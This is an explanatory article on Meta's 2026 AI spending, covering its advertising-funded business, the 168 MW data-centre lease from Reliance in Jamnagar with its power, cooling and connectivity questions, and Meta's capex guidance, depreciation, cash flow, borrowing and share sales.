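# Meta's 2026 AI infrastructure spending, job cuts and overseas leasing, as seen in its data-centre deal with Reliance in India

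## Why an advertising company is buying so much computing power

Meta Platforms is the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Threads. In June 2026 it agreed to lease a data centre for artificial intelligence (AI) in Jamnagar, a city in western India. Reliance Industries, one of India's largest companies, will build and run it. A few weeks earlier, Meta had raised the top of its range for 2026 capital spending to $145 billion and begun to cut about 8,000 jobs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also buy huge amounts of computing power, but they rent much of it to other firms. Meta's business is selling advertisements, so it has to earn back the money in some way other than renting out computing power.

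### Advertising pays for nearly everything

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $60.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026, of which $59.4 billion, or nearly 98%, came from advertising. Another $1 billion came from other sources within its apps, mainly businesses paying to message customers on WhatsApp and people paying for subscriptions. Reality Labs, the division that makes smart glasses and virtual-reality headsets, brought in $431 million. About 3.6 billion people use at least one of Meta's apps on a given day, most of them for free, and businesses pay to advertise to them.

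Advertising revenue is the number of ads Meta shows times the average price of an ad. In that quarter the number rose 14% from a year earlier and the price rose 12%, which together account for the 27% growth in advertising revenue that Meta reported (1.14 × 1.12 is about 1.28, allowing for rounding). Meta uses AI to get people to spend more time in its apps, which leaves room for more ads, and to make each ad bring in more sales, which makes advertisers willing to pay more for it.

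### What the computers do

Instagram has far more posts than anyone could look at, so when someone opens the app, one program (retrieval) picks a short list of candidates. Another (ranking) predicts what the person would do with each post, such as watch it to the end or scroll past, and orders the list using those predictions.

Meta chooses ads in a similar way, but also takes into account what advertisers will pay. In simplified form, the system multiplies an advertiser's offer for a sale by the chance that the viewer will buy. If a shoe shop offers $20 per sale and the chance of a sale is 1%, showing its ad is worth 20 cents to Meta. If a furniture shop offers $50 and the chance is 0.2%, showing its ad is worth 10 cents, so Meta shows the shoe ad. If the predictions are off, Meta shows the wrong ad and earns less.

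Each prediction takes a great deal of simple arithmetic. Accelerators, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells, are chips that do thousands of small calculations at once, far more than an ordinary processor does. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, for example, takes a billion small multiplications. None of them depends on the result of another, so an accelerator can do thousands at the same time.

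Meta's predictions also need increasing amounts of computing power. On Meta's call with analysts on 29 July (Meta, 2026), chief financial officer Susan Li said that a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now processes every public post in Instagram's feed and in Reels, its short-video section, to identify things like topic and tone. She also said that one improvement to the ranking of Reels had raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%, and that newer advertising models had together produced 8.3% more ad clicks on Facebook and 15.7% more conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wanted).

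If advertising revenue rose in step with sessions, which is a big assumption, a 0.15% gain would be worth about $89 million in one quarter, so a single software change would pay for a lot of chips. The gains are Meta's own figures, and Li did not explain how the company measured them. Li also partly credited a better economy and favourable exchange rates for higher ad prices. AI is probably helping the advertising business, but nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the 27% it accounts for.

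Meta also offers AI products that people talk to directly. Meta AI is a general assistant inside the apps. Business agents answer customers on behalf of companies, and by July more than a million businesses were using them every week. Movida, a Brazilian car rental firm, used one to handle bookings on WhatsApp, and it dealt with 85% of conversations without human help. In August Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that carries out tasks such as shopping for its user. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by late October.

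Meta needs computing power both to train its own models for these products and to run them. Training creates or improves a model by adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until its output gets better. Meta's engineers used training to make Muse Wonder, which the company released in October. Running a finished model is called inference. Chips do this when a Muse user asks for a cheap flight to Denver and the model produces a reply.

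Another difference is that training costs the same however many people use the model, while the cost of inference grows with use. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and one cent per answer to run (invented numbers). A billion answers would add $10 million to the bill, and a trillion would add $10 billion. In 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026), a Chinese translation of Meta's October earnings call, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg describes training as a large fixed cost and argues that a company with a leading model should therefore take on as much high-margin inference work as it can. Muse is not yet at that stage. It uses a lot of computing power, Meta has not released it worldwide, and Zuckerberg expects to make it at least ten times more efficient within a year.

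In July, an analyst asked Zuckerberg why Meta trains its own models when other developers release "open-weight" models that anyone can download for free. He replied that open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that it would be risky for Meta to depend on other companies continuing to release them. The second reason would hold even if open models caught up, and it seems the better one for a company that plans to offer AI to billions of people.

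Zuckerberg said that "a substantial amount" of Meta's computing goes to training, without giving a percentage. The share matters because better ad ranking can pay for itself within months, while training a frontier model is a bet on products that earn very little so far. Meta's good advertising results are much stronger evidence for spending on ranking than for spending on frontier models. Li said that even the advertising and social media business was short of computing and had plenty of places where more would earn a return. If that is right, Meta could use more chips even if Muse failed.

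### No cloud business to fall back on

Amazon, Microsoft and Google run cloud businesses (AWS, Azure and Google Cloud), which rent out computing over the internet. A bank might rent time on a Microsoft server, for example, which helps pay for the machine. If Microsoft buys too many servers, it can look for more customers. Meta has had no large cloud business. Dina (2026), in *Zuckerberg*, called cloud a lower-margin service business that Meta had never run. So when Meta buys too many servers, it has to find a use for the extra ones itself.

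In October 2025, Zuckerberg said that Meta could use any short-term surplus of computing power for recommendations and advertising, and could also explore selling it to outsiders, according to Wallstreetcn's *Meta conference call* (2025). On 1 July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Meta was building a cloud business to sell its surplus. The plans were still in development and could change, according to The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026). Investors liked the idea, and Meta's shares rose more than 10%. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI computing and have Meta as a big customer, fell by 10.8% and 12.4%.

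Zuckerberg confirmed on 9 July that Meta was exploring selling computing power, which he said "makes sense". By the earnings call three weeks later, this was still only something Meta would "potentially" do. Zuckerberg said other companies were offering to buy Meta's capacity for well over what it had paid, but that it would be foolish to sell all of it for a quick profit, because selling "intelligence" (the output of AI models) should carry a much higher margin than selling raw computing power.

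That argument is reasonable, but it depends on Meta having models that customers will pay for. Meta would have to compete with other AI labs to sell them, and Zuckerberg admitted that serving large companies was a somewhat new skill for Meta. Renting out servers would bring in money now, because buyers are already asking for them.

Meta already sells access to its models. In July it was offering Muse Spark 1.1 through a public API, an interface that lets a developer's software send requests to the model. On the October call, according to 东方财富网's translation, Zuckerberg described a new enterprise platform with API access, a product called Muse Code and other services for companies. His opening remarks did not mention renting out raw computing power, so that business seems to be only a plan so far. Advertising still brought in $63.1 billion of the third quarter's $64.6 billion in revenue, again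 about 98%.

On Meta's July call, an analyst asked why a company with so many offers to buy its computing power was buying more from other suppliers. Zuckerberg replied that there is nowhere near enough computing power to meet demand, including Meta's own. Although this doesn't explain why Meta would sell any, it helps explain why the company is adding capacity in several ways at once, from building its own data centres to leasing one in India.

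### Megawatts, capex and guidance

Companies give the size of a data centre in megawatts (MW), meaning the electrical power it can supply. A kettle draws about two kilowatts, so one megawatt would run 500 kettles. Power is a useful measure because operators replace the chips every few years, while the grid connection and much of the building stay. A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW), the planned size of a data centre in El Paso, Texas, that Meta announced with the investment firm BlackRock in July. Megawatts are only a rough guide to how much computing a site can do, since newer chips usually do more with the same electricity.

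Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, while running expenses include wages and electricity. If Meta buys a server for $50,000 and expects to use it for five years, the full $50,000 counts as capex in the year of purchase. When Meta calculates its profit, it deducts $10,000 a year over those five years, a charge called depreciation. It deducts the cost of the server's electricity in full as the electricity is used. This is why Meta could report $31.1 billion of capex in the second quarter but only $6.4 billion of depreciation and amortisation (the same kind of charge for assets such as patents). Most of the cost of this year's servers will reduce profits in later years.

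Guidance is a company's published forecast of its own results, usually a range. Meta's July guidance for third-quarter revenue was $61 billion to $64 billion. Actual revenue was $64.6 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*), above the top of that range. The $145 billion is also the top of a range. It is the most Meta expects to spend in 2026, and the company can revise it every quarter.

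### Reliance, and the order of events

Reliance Industries is a conglomerate chaired by Mukesh Ambani. It has businesses in oil refining, petrochemicals and retail, and its subsidiary Jio runs India's largest mobile network. Its giant oil refinery is in Jamnagar, in the state of Gujarat.

The job cuts, the higher spending range and the Indian deal came within seven weeks in the spring of 2026. Bloomberg's report on the cloud plan came later, as did the launch of Muse.

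- **23 April:** Meta announced the job cuts.
- **29 April:** Meta raised its 2026 capex range to $125–145 billion, a change that MarketBeat (2026) recorded in its summary of that day's earnings call. Meta (2026) put the increase down mainly to higher prices for components and, to a lesser extent, to data centre costs for capacity in future years.
- **20 May:** The job cuts began.
- **10 June:** Meta's deal with Reliance for the Jamnagar data centre.

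## What Meta and Reliance agreed in Jamnagar

Meta and Reliance each announced the deal on 10 June 2026, and their announcements mostly agree. Both companies gave the data centre's capacity as 168 MW, and neither disclosed a price.

### Who does what

Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Meta to Develop AI-Enabled Data Centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat* (2026) lists what the company will provide: design, construction, management of utilities, renewable power, network connections and "fully managed operational services". Meta therefore deals with one supplier instead of hiring a builder, a power company, a telecoms firm and a maintenance contractor. This makes it clear who is responsible if something breaks, but it also leaves Meta with few alternatives if Reliance falls behind.

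The data centre is built-to-suit, meaning Reliance builds it to Meta's specification. Reliance describes the project as Meta's first built-to-suit capacity in India. A company can get computing space faster by renting part of a finished building, but it then has to accept the existing floors, power lines and cooling. Racks of AI chips are heavy and very hot, so a building designed for ordinary servers may not suit them.

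Reliance is to deliver the 168 MW "within two years", or by about June 2028 if the two years began with the announcement. Landlords usually deliver data centres with working power and cooling but no servers, which the tenant then needs time to install. Meta could therefore start using the site somewhat later than the delivery date, or earlier if Reliance hands it over in parts.

Reliance said the site would serve Meta's global infrastructure, including its core business and AI computing, while Meta put more emphasis on India and on bringing its products and AI closer to people there. The site could do both, since the same servers could rank Reels for someone in Pune in the evening and serve users in Brazil while India sleeps. Neither company said how the site would be divided between training and inference.

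Meta also said it would cover the full cost of the site's energy and water. If the site drew 168 MW all year, it would use about 1.47 billion kilowatt-hours (168,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours). At a hypothetical price of five cents per kilowatt-hour, Meta would pay about $74 million a year, and each extra cent would add roughly $15 million. Since Reliance supplies the electricity, the "full cost" is probably whatever Reliance charges, which could include a profit. If the price follows Reliance's own costs instead of being fixed, Meta would pay more whenever Reliance had to buy expensive power from someone else.

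### How much of the site Meta is leasing

Meta wrote that Reliance will build a data centre with 168 MW of capacity, "which Meta will lease". This most naturally means that Meta will lease all 168 MW, though Reliance's wording, "Meta will lease capacity from the facility", could mean all of it or only part. A built-to-suit contract fits a lease of the full capacity, since a landlord doesn't usually design a building around a tenant who wants only some of it.

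Meta also called the 168 MW the "first phase" of the facility. Neither company said Meta would be the only tenant in later phases, so Reliance might be free to lease them to others if Meta doesn't use its option to expand.

ThePrint's *Meta, Reliance team up to build 168 MW AI data centre* (2026) reports that Meta won't own the infrastructure. This is surely true of the building, but "infrastructure" could also include the servers, and it is unclear from the companies' announcements who owns those.

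### What the companies have not disclosed

The announcements leave out most of what an investor would need to value the deal:

- the rent
- the length of the lease
- the size, price and expiry date of the option to expand
- who buys the servers
- whether 168 MW is the power for the computers alone or for the whole site
- what Reliance owes Meta if it delivers late

The rent depends heavily on the length of the lease. Neither company has given a figure for the building's cost, but at an assumed $10 million per megawatt it would be $1.68 billion. To recover that over five years, Reliance would need $336 million a year before interest and profit, compared with $112 million a year over 15 years. *Reliance to Develop 168 MW Data Centre for Meta in Jamnagar, Gujarat* (Dey, 2026) calls the lease "long-term". Neither company used that phrase, though it would be odd for Reliance to build to Meta's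 design and let Meta leave after a few years.

The option to expand could be worth a lot or very little, depending on how the rent is set. Suppose Meta can lease another 168 MW at a fixed rent of $100 per kilowatt per month, and the market rent rises to $130 by 2028. Using the option would save Meta about $60 million a year. If the option only lets Meta expand at the market rent, Meta gets priority but no discount. That is still useful when computing power is scarce, but it's a much smaller benefit.

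The servers are probably the most expensive gap, because the chips in an AI data centre usually cost more than the building. Reliance's list of services covers nearly everything else. Meta will probably buy the servers itself, since tenants in most leases of this kind bring their own and Meta chooses its chips to suit its own software. However, "fully managed" services could conceivably include some equipment. Who buys the servers also affects where the cost appears in Meta's accounts, which a later section explains.

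Meta and Reliance also haven't said whether the 168 MW is the site's total power or only the power for computing. The total includes cooling, lighting and losses in electrical equipment. The ratio of total power to computing power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE). At a PUE of 1.3, the site would have about 129 MW for computing if 168 MW is the total, or draw about 218 MW in total if 168 MW is for computing alone. Landlords often quote the computing figure because that is what tenants pay for.

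### Renewable power after dark

Both companies say renewable energy will power the site. This will be difficult because a data centre needs electricity at all hours, and solar panels produce none at night.

Reliance is developing a solar and battery project in Kutch, an arid region across the gulf from Jamnagar. According to Reliance Industries' *49th AGM Transcript* (2026), the record of its annual shareholder meeting, the project covers 550,000 acres and will eventually generate more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about 3% of India's electricity needs. A dedicated transmission line will carry power to Jamnagar.

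Batteries are meant to make this supply continuous. The panels would charge them during the day while also powering the data centre, and the batteries would take over after sunset. In a sunny place, panels average about a quarter of their peak output over day and night, so a steady 168 MW would take around 670 MW of panels, and somewhat more to make up for energy lost in the batteries. To cover 14 hours when the sun is too weak, the batteries would have to hold about 2,350 megawatt-hours.

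Reliance is planning on a much larger scale than that. It aims to install 55 MW of panels and 150 megawatt-hours of batteries per day at peak. At that rate, it could install enough panels for Meta's site in less than two weeks and enough batteries in about 16 days. The finished Kutch project would average more than 4,500 MW over the year, so Meta's site would need less than 4% of its output.

A run of cloudy days is a harder problem than a single night. Batteries sized for 14 hours are empty by the next morning, and they can't recharge if the panels produce little that day. The monsoon brings weeks of cloud to western India. It is also the windy season there, so wind farms would help, but Reliance describes the Kutch project as solar and batteries. Reliance could also oversize the project, draw on the public grid or run generators. Neither company has said what the backup for Meta's site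 will be. The choice affects the claim about renewable energy, because much of the power on India's grid comes from coal.

The claim that Meta's power will come from Kutch is also an inference. Reliance told shareholders that Kutch would supply its own AI data centre in Jamnagar. Reliance Industries' *Financial Results Presentation Q1 FY27* (2026), published on 17 July, says Kutch will provide round-the-clock electricity for the company's refinery, clean-energy factories, planned green fuel plants and unnamed "data centers". Since Reliance has promised Meta renewable power in the same city, Kutch is the obvious source. But the refinery and the factories will need the same electricity, and the companies haven't said who would get priority in a shortage.

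### Cooling with seawater

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a 168 MW data centre gives off about as much heat as 84,000 kettles boiling non-stop. The cooling system has to remove this heat or the chips shut down.

Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water. If evaporation removed all the heat from a 168 MW site, it would use about six million litres a day, plus some extra to flush out the minerals left behind. In a dry region, that would take a lot of fresh water from farms and households.

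Reliance Industries plans to cool the coastal Jamnagar site with desalinated seawater. Desalination usually involves pushing seawater through a very fine membrane that holds back the salt. This takes roughly 3.5 kilowatt-hours per thousand litres, so desalinating six million litres a day would take about 21,000 kilowatt-hours, or around half a percent of the data centre's own daily use. Desalination would therefore avoid using scarce fresh water for little extra electricity, though the plant would also produce very salty waste water, which usually goes into the sea.

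The actual amount of water could be much smaller. Some newer data centres circulate the same liquid in a closed loop and cool it with outside air, which saves water but takes more electricity in hot weather. Neither company has said which cooling design the Jamnagar site will use or how much water it will need.

### Cables and fibre

Reliance says Jamnagar is well connected because it is near the landing stations on India's west coast, where undersea cables come ashore, and because Jio has an extensive fibre network on land. Jio's fibre links the site to Indian users and to the undersea cables, which connect it to the rest of the world.

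Most of the western cables land in Mumbai, nearly 500 km from Jamnagar in a straight line. The distance adds little delay, because light travels through fibre at about 200,000 km per second and covers 500 km in 2.5 milliseconds. Having several separate routes matters more, because then one cut cable doesn't isolate the site. Meta also plans to use its own network investments, including its subsea cable Project Waterworth.

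A data centre in Jamnagar shortens the distance that requests from users in India have to travel, though being near users doesn't help with training AI models. A request from Delhi to Jamnagar and back covers about 2,000 km, which takes light around 10 milliseconds. The round trip to Virginia is roughly 24,000 km and takes at least 120 milliseconds. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer wouldn't notice the difference. It is more noticeable in a spoken conversation with an AI, or in an app that has to exchange several messages with the server before anything appears on the screen.

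### The separate contracts for nearly 1 GW

On the same day, Meta announced contracts with two Indian clean-energy companies. CleanMax will supply 837 MW from new solar and wind projects in Rajasthan and Karnataka, and Fourth Partner Energy will supply 88 MW from projects in Tamil Nadu, Karnataka, Maharashtra and Uttar Pradesh. The contracts total 925 MW, which Meta calls "nearly 1GW".

None of those projects is in the data centre's state, Gujarat, and Meta described the contracts as separate from the lease and additional to the renewable energy that Reliance will provide. Their stated purposes are to support Meta's infrastructure in India with renewable power and to address its "value chain emissions" there, meaning emissions from suppliers and others it does business with.

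Meta has a global goal of "matching" all its operations with 100% clean and renewable energy. To do this, a company adds up the electricity it used over a period, usually a year, and contracts for the same amount of renewable generation. That electricity doesn't have to be generated where or when the company uses power.

Suppose an office in Mumbai uses 100 megawatt-hours, all of it at night, and its owner contracts for 100 megawatt-hours from a solar farm in Rajasthan. On an annual count the office is 100% matched, even though the solar farm produced nothing while the office was using power. The office ran on whatever the grid was supplying, probably a lot of coal power. A stricter method compares use and generation hour by hour, and by that method the office would be 0% matched.

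Annual matching can still cut emissions. A long contract from Meta makes it easier for a developer to borrow money to build the solar farm, which replaces some coal power during the day. The benefit depends on whether the project would have gone ahead without the contract. Meta says the projects are new, which is a good sign, but they might have found another buyer.

The type of contract also matters. A company can buy the electricity itself or only certificates, each giving the holder the right to claim one megawatt-hour of renewable generation. Certificates alone often bring a developer much less money than a long-term promise to buy the power, so they usually do less to get projects built. Meta said it had "contracted" the energy, which could mean either.

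If the 925 MW of projects averaged a quarter of their maximum output, they would generate about 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, more than the 1.47 billion that a 168 MW site could use. Meta could therefore match Jamnagar's electricity use on paper even if Reliance's renewable supply fell short. Meta hasn't said it would use the contracts this way, and doing so would be weaker than the two companies' promise of renewable energy for the site itself.

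### From shareholder to tenant

Meta and Reliance have been partners since 2020, when Meta invested $5.7 billion in Jio Platforms, the Reliance subsidiary that includes the mobile network. Meta got just under 10% of the company, according to Baxtel's *Meta signs 168MW data center pact at Reliance Gujarat campus*. Baxtel also mentions reports from 2024 that Meta was looking at space in a Reliance data centre in Chennai, on the other side of India.

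In 2025 Meta and Reliance added a joint venture to sell AI tools to businesses. Storyboard18's *Jio IPO, Reliance–Google–Meta partnerships* (2025) covered it among the partnerships around Reliance's shareholder meeting on 29 August that year. Outlook Money's *Reliance Industries share price jumps* puts Reliance's stake at 70% and Meta's at 30%. The venture adapts Llama, Meta's family of open models, for Indian companies and hosts it in India, so a bank, for instance, could build an assistant for its staff without sending customer records abroad.

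In 2020 Meta bought shares in Jio, a Reliance company. Under the data-centre deal, it will pay rent to Jio's parent company, Reliance Industries, so its Jio stake doesn't give it a share of that rent. If Reliance pays Jio to connect the site, Meta would benefit slightly as a Jio shareholder.

The older ties probably made the lease easier to agree, since each company already knew how the other did business. They may also make it harder for Meta to be tough with Reliance, because a dispute over a late building could affect their joint venture. But Reliance also has more to lose than an ordinary landlord if it lets Meta down. On 19 June, nine days after the data centre deal, the board of Jio Platforms approved a draft prospectus for selling shares to the public. A listing would put a market price on Meta's stake.

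### How far construction has got

Reliance announced plans for a gigawatt-scale data centre campus in Jamnagar in 2024. Baxtel found it unclear whether Meta's 168 MW is part of those plans or an addition to them. Meta's announcement doesn't settle this. It places Meta's site in the same city as "one of the largest data center campuses in the world", which Reliance is developing. If the 168 MW is part of the original gigawatt, Meta has taken about a sixth of the capacity Reliance had already planned; otherwise, the deal expands the campus.

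The part of the campus closest to completion is for Reliance itself. According to Business Today's *Reliance Intelligence is building a sovereign AI backbone in Jamnagar* (2026), Akash Ambani, who runs Jio Platforms, told shareholders on 19 June that the first 120 MW would start operating by the end of 2026. Reliance Intelligence, the group's AI business, will use it to offer AI services to Indian consumers, companies and government bodies. This capacity is separate from Meta's 168 MW, which is due about 18 months later. Reliance is also deploying Nvidia's GB300 chips for its own AI business, but it has announced no chips for Meta's site.

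If the first 120 MW opens on time, Reliance will have taken about two years to go from announcing the campus to running the first part of it. Reliance has about the same amount of time to deliver Meta's capacity, so a late opening would make that deadline look less secure.

The power supply was less advanced. Reliance had awarded the construction contracts for the transmission line from Kutch in June, and construction was under way. In mid-July Reliance Industries was still doing development and engineering work on the solar project. It aimed to start installing panels after the monsoon, which usually leaves Gujarat around the end of September, and to have the line ready to carry power before the end of the year. It did not expect to reach its full pace of 55 MW of panels a day until 2027.

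That is a tight schedule for the 120 MW, which Reliance has said will run entirely on solar power from Kutch. Reliance would have about three months to install the panels and batteries before it reaches full speed. The data centre may well start on electricity from other sources and switch to solar later. Meta's site has until 2028, so the Kutch project could run a year late and still be ready for it.

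Reliance is also still finishing the factory that would make the batteries. It planned to open enough of the plant in 2026 to make 40 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year. That is 17 times what Meta's site would need for one night, so even a slow start might be enough for Meta if the batteries didn't go to other projects first. The panel factory was further along, having made nearly 1 GW of modules by June, more than the roughly 670 MW that a 168 MW site would need.

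A lack of money is unlikely to hold Reliance back. It spent ₹38,682 crore (about $4.1 billion) on capital projects between April and June, more than twice the assumed $1.68 billion cost of Meta's building. Its net debt was $13 billion, well below the $21.5 billion it earned over the previous 12 months before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

Reliance did not mention Meta's data centre in the July presentation or say whether Meta had used its option to expand. The omission is not a sign of trouble, because the deal was only five weeks old and Reliance also had a refinery, a phone network and more than 20,000 shops to tell investors about.

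## What the $145 billion figure is and how Meta pays for it

Meta's 2026 capital spending range of $135 billion to $145 billion covers every server, building and cable that Meta pays for during the year, including those that run the ordinary parts of Facebook. News reports sometimes treat the range as a budget for AI. For example, dpa-AFX reported in *Meta investiert mindestens 135 Milliarden Dollar in KI* (2026) that Meta would invest at least $135 billion in AI infrastructure.

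Most of the money probably goes to AI in some form. In January, Meta (2026) attributed the growth in spending to its core business and to Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI research division, but didn't say how much each would get.

The $145 billion is not an AI budget, because it includes spending on other things and leaves out a lot of what Meta spends on AI. It excludes running expenses such as researchers' pay and rented servers. If Meta buys $1 billion of servers, for example, the whole amount counts as capex, but none of it would if Meta paid a cloud company the same amount to use similar servers.

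Little or none of the $145 billion is likely to go to Jamnagar, because Reliance is paying for the building and Meta would not need servers there until about 2028.

### How the range has changed

| Date of forecast | Range for 2026 capex | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2026 | $115–135 billion | $125 billion |
| 29 April 2026 | $125–145 billion | $135 billion |
| 29 July 2026 | $130–145 billion | $137.5 billion |
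| 21 October 2026 | $135–145 billion | $140 billion |

The top of the range is about twice the $72.2 billion Meta spent in 2025. In October 2025 Meta said that capex would grow by a "notably larger" dollar amount in 2026 than in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26 revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*. Capex grew by $33 billion in 2025, and the latest range implies growth of $63 billion to $73 billion in 2026.

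Meta has raised the top of the range only once, in April. Since then it has raised only the bottom, as companies usually do when less of the year is left to forecast. The July range was $130 billion to $145 billion, which The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) misreports as an increase from the first figure to the second. According to Gerut, analysts' average forecast before the October results was about $140 billion, the midpoint of the range Meta then announced.

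### Why more money need not mean more computing

Higher component prices were the main reason for April's $10 billion increase. Suppose Meta had planned to spend $60 billion on a million servers at $60,000 each. A 10% price rise would add $6 billion to capex without giving Meta any more computing power.

The smaller reason for the increase was data centre costs for capacity in future years. If Meta pays in 2026 for the land, foundations and electrical equipment for a building that opens in 2028, that spending counts as 2026 capex but adds no computing power until the building opens.

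Meta hasn't said how much of the $10 billion increase each reason accounts for. The midpoint of the range rose by 8%, so an 8% rise in the average price of everything Meta buys would explain the whole increase. But newer servers may do far more work even if they cost more, so computing power could also grow faster than spending. Nobody can work out how much computing power Meta is adding from the dollar figure alone, and a doubling of capex since 2025 doesn't mean Meta is adding it twice as fast.

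### A very large fourth quarter

Meta spent $19.84 billion in the first quarter and $31.08 billion in the second. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) gives $34.91 billion for the third, bringing the nine-month total to about $85.8 billion. To land in its full-year range, Meta would have to spend $49 billion to $59 billion in the fourth quarter. Even the low end would be 41% more than it spent in the third.

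This looks hard to achieve, especially as Meta spent about $6 billion less in the third quarter than the $41 billion investors had expected. Still, Meta raised the bottom of its range the same day it reported the lower spending. It knows what it has ordered and when the bills are due, so raising the bottom with ten weeks left would be strange if it expected to spend less than that.

Much of the gap is probably due to timing, because Meta counts capex when it pays for something, which can be weeks or months after delivery. Its accounts show that the value of its property and equipment rose by $49.3 billion between January and June, after roughly $12 billion of depreciation, so Meta must have added about $61 billion of assets. But it paid only $49.1 billion for purchases. Most of the $12 billion difference is probably equipment that Meta had received but not yet paid for, plus some that it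 took on finance leases.

The same effect could bring capex in below the forecast in December. If Meta pays a $5 billion bill on 4 January instead of 28 December, its 2026 capex falls by $5 billion, even though it has the same servers. A result slightly below $135 billion would therefore be poor evidence that Meta had cut back.

### When the spending reaches profit

Most of this spending hasn't yet reduced Meta's profit, because depreciation spreads the cost over several years. In 2025, capex was $72.2 billion, while depreciation and amortisation came to $18.6 billion. That charge rose to $12.4 billion in the first half of 2026, 50% more than a year earlier.

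As a rough example, if Meta spent $140 billion in 2026, with $90 billion going to servers that last five years and $50 billion to buildings that last 25, the servers would add $18 billion a year to depreciation and the buildings $2 billion. The total of $20 billion in each of the next five years would be more than Meta's whole depreciation charge for 2025. The split between servers and buildings is invented, since Meta doesn't publish it.

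These charges also accumulate. If Meta spent the same amount in both 2027 and 2028, the yearly charge from those three years of spending alone would reach $60 billion. Meta's operating profit in 2025, its best year in this comparison, was $83.3 billion. Revenue would have to grow a lot to keep profit at that level.

Annual depreciation depends heavily on how long the servers last. If better chips made them obsolete after four years, it would be $22.5 billion instead of $18 billion. Depreciation starts only when an asset is ready for use, so a half-built data centre doesn't yet reduce profit. Meta's profits can therefore look healthy for some time after it commits to the spending.

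### Less and less cash left over

Cash flow gives an earlier warning than profit because buying a server reduces Meta's cash by the full price when Meta pays, but reduces profit gradually as the server depreciates. Meta defines free cash flow as the cash from its operations minus purchases of property and equipment and principal payments on finance leases.

| 2026 | Cash from operations | Capex | Free cash flow |
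|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $32.2 billion | $19.8 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Second quarter | $31.9 billion | $31.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Third quarter | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | –$2.1 billion |
| Nine months | $96.9 billion | $85.8 billion | $11.1 billion |

The third-quarter figure for cash from operations is the sum of the other two. It is consistent with the nine-month figure of $97 billion in Eastmoney's *Meta预计2026年资本开支最高1450亿美元 计划通过股权融资等方式支持AI投资* (2026). Cash from operations was about the same each quarter, while capex rose 76% from the first quarter to the third. The shortfall was Meta's first in more than a decade, according to *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (Almazora, 2026). In 2025 Meta had $43.6 billion of free cash flow.

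Meta needs positive free cash flow to break even, because it also pays dividends and pays tax on behalf of employees when they receive shares as part of their pay. In the second quarter, those two items cost $1.4 billion and $4.3 billion, while free cash flow was $0.8 billion. That left Meta about $4.9 billion short before any acquisitions or loan repayments.

Low tax bills have helped Meta pay for its spending. In the first half of 2026 it paid $2 billion of income tax in cash on pre-tax profit of $40.5 billion, down from $5.5 billion of tax a year earlier. The main reason is probably the American tax law of 2025, which lets companies deduct the full cost of much new equipment in the year they start using it, instead of spreading the deduction over several years. At the federal rate of 21%, a $50,000 server can cut that year's tax by $10,500. The tax saving covers part of the equipment's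 cost at first, but it leaves Meta less to deduct in later years, and it shrinks if Meta stops increasing its spending.

Free cash flow will probably be worse in the fourth quarter. Even if operations bring in $40 billion, more than in any quarter of 2025 or 2026 so far, capex of $49 billion to $59 billion would leave free cash flow between minus $9 billion and minus $19 billion.

### Borrowing more and buying back nothing

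Meta's long-term debt rose from $28.8 billion at the end of 2024 to $58.7 billion a year later. It borrowed another $24.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, bringing the total to $83.7 billion by the end of June. At an assumed interest rate of 5%, the second-quarter borrowing would cost about $1.2 billion a year.

Meta could easily pay this, but its finances are much weaker than they were. At the end of 2024 it held about $49 billion more in cash and marketable securities (investments it can sell quickly) than it owed in long-term debt. By 30 September 2026 it held $82.45 billion against debt of $80.92 billion, according to Reuters' *Meta launches US$35B stock offering to fund AI expansion* (2026), so the difference had shrunk to $1.5 billion.

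Meta has also stopped buying back its own shares. Buybacks return money to shareholders and leave each remaining share with a slightly larger part of the business. Meta spent $26.3 billion on them in 2025, all in the first nine months, and nothing in the first half of 2026. Stopping them frees up more cash than most cost savings could. But Meta still gives employees new shares, so the number of shares is now rising slowly, and in the second quarter it was about 1% higher than a year earlier.

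Meta could also free up some money from Reality Labs, which lost $19.2 billion in 2025 and $8.6 billion in the first half of 2026. In October Meta said it would move some of the division's investment to AI, and Zuckerberg said he expected its losses to shrink. Meta has given no amount. Even closing Reality Labs would cover only about a seventh of a year's capex at the current rate. The job cuts would save less than that, as the next section shows.

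### Selling shares after years of buying them

On 26 October Meta announced plans to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares. Morningstar's *Meta Plans $35 Billion Stock Offering to Power AI Buildout* (2026) breaks this into $22.5 billion of ordinary Class A shares, $12.5 billion of convertible preferred shares and up to $60 billion of shares that Meta could sell gradually from early 2027. Meta then increased the Class A part to $25 billion, raising the possible total to $97.5 billion.

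The Class A share sale may not help pay for 2026. Meta used forward sale agreements, in which banks borrow existing shares and sell them to investors right away, then later pay Meta for newly issued shares. This lets Meta secure a price close to today's while delaying both the cash and the increase in its share count. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026) reports that Meta expects about $24.9 billion before expenses and that the agreements must settle by 19 November 2027.

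The preferred shares normally pay a fixed dividend for a few years and then turn into ordinary shares, so Meta gets the cash early and existing shareholders' stakes shrink later. Meta said it would use this money for "general corporate purposes", a term broad enough to cover buying chips or paying a legal settlement.

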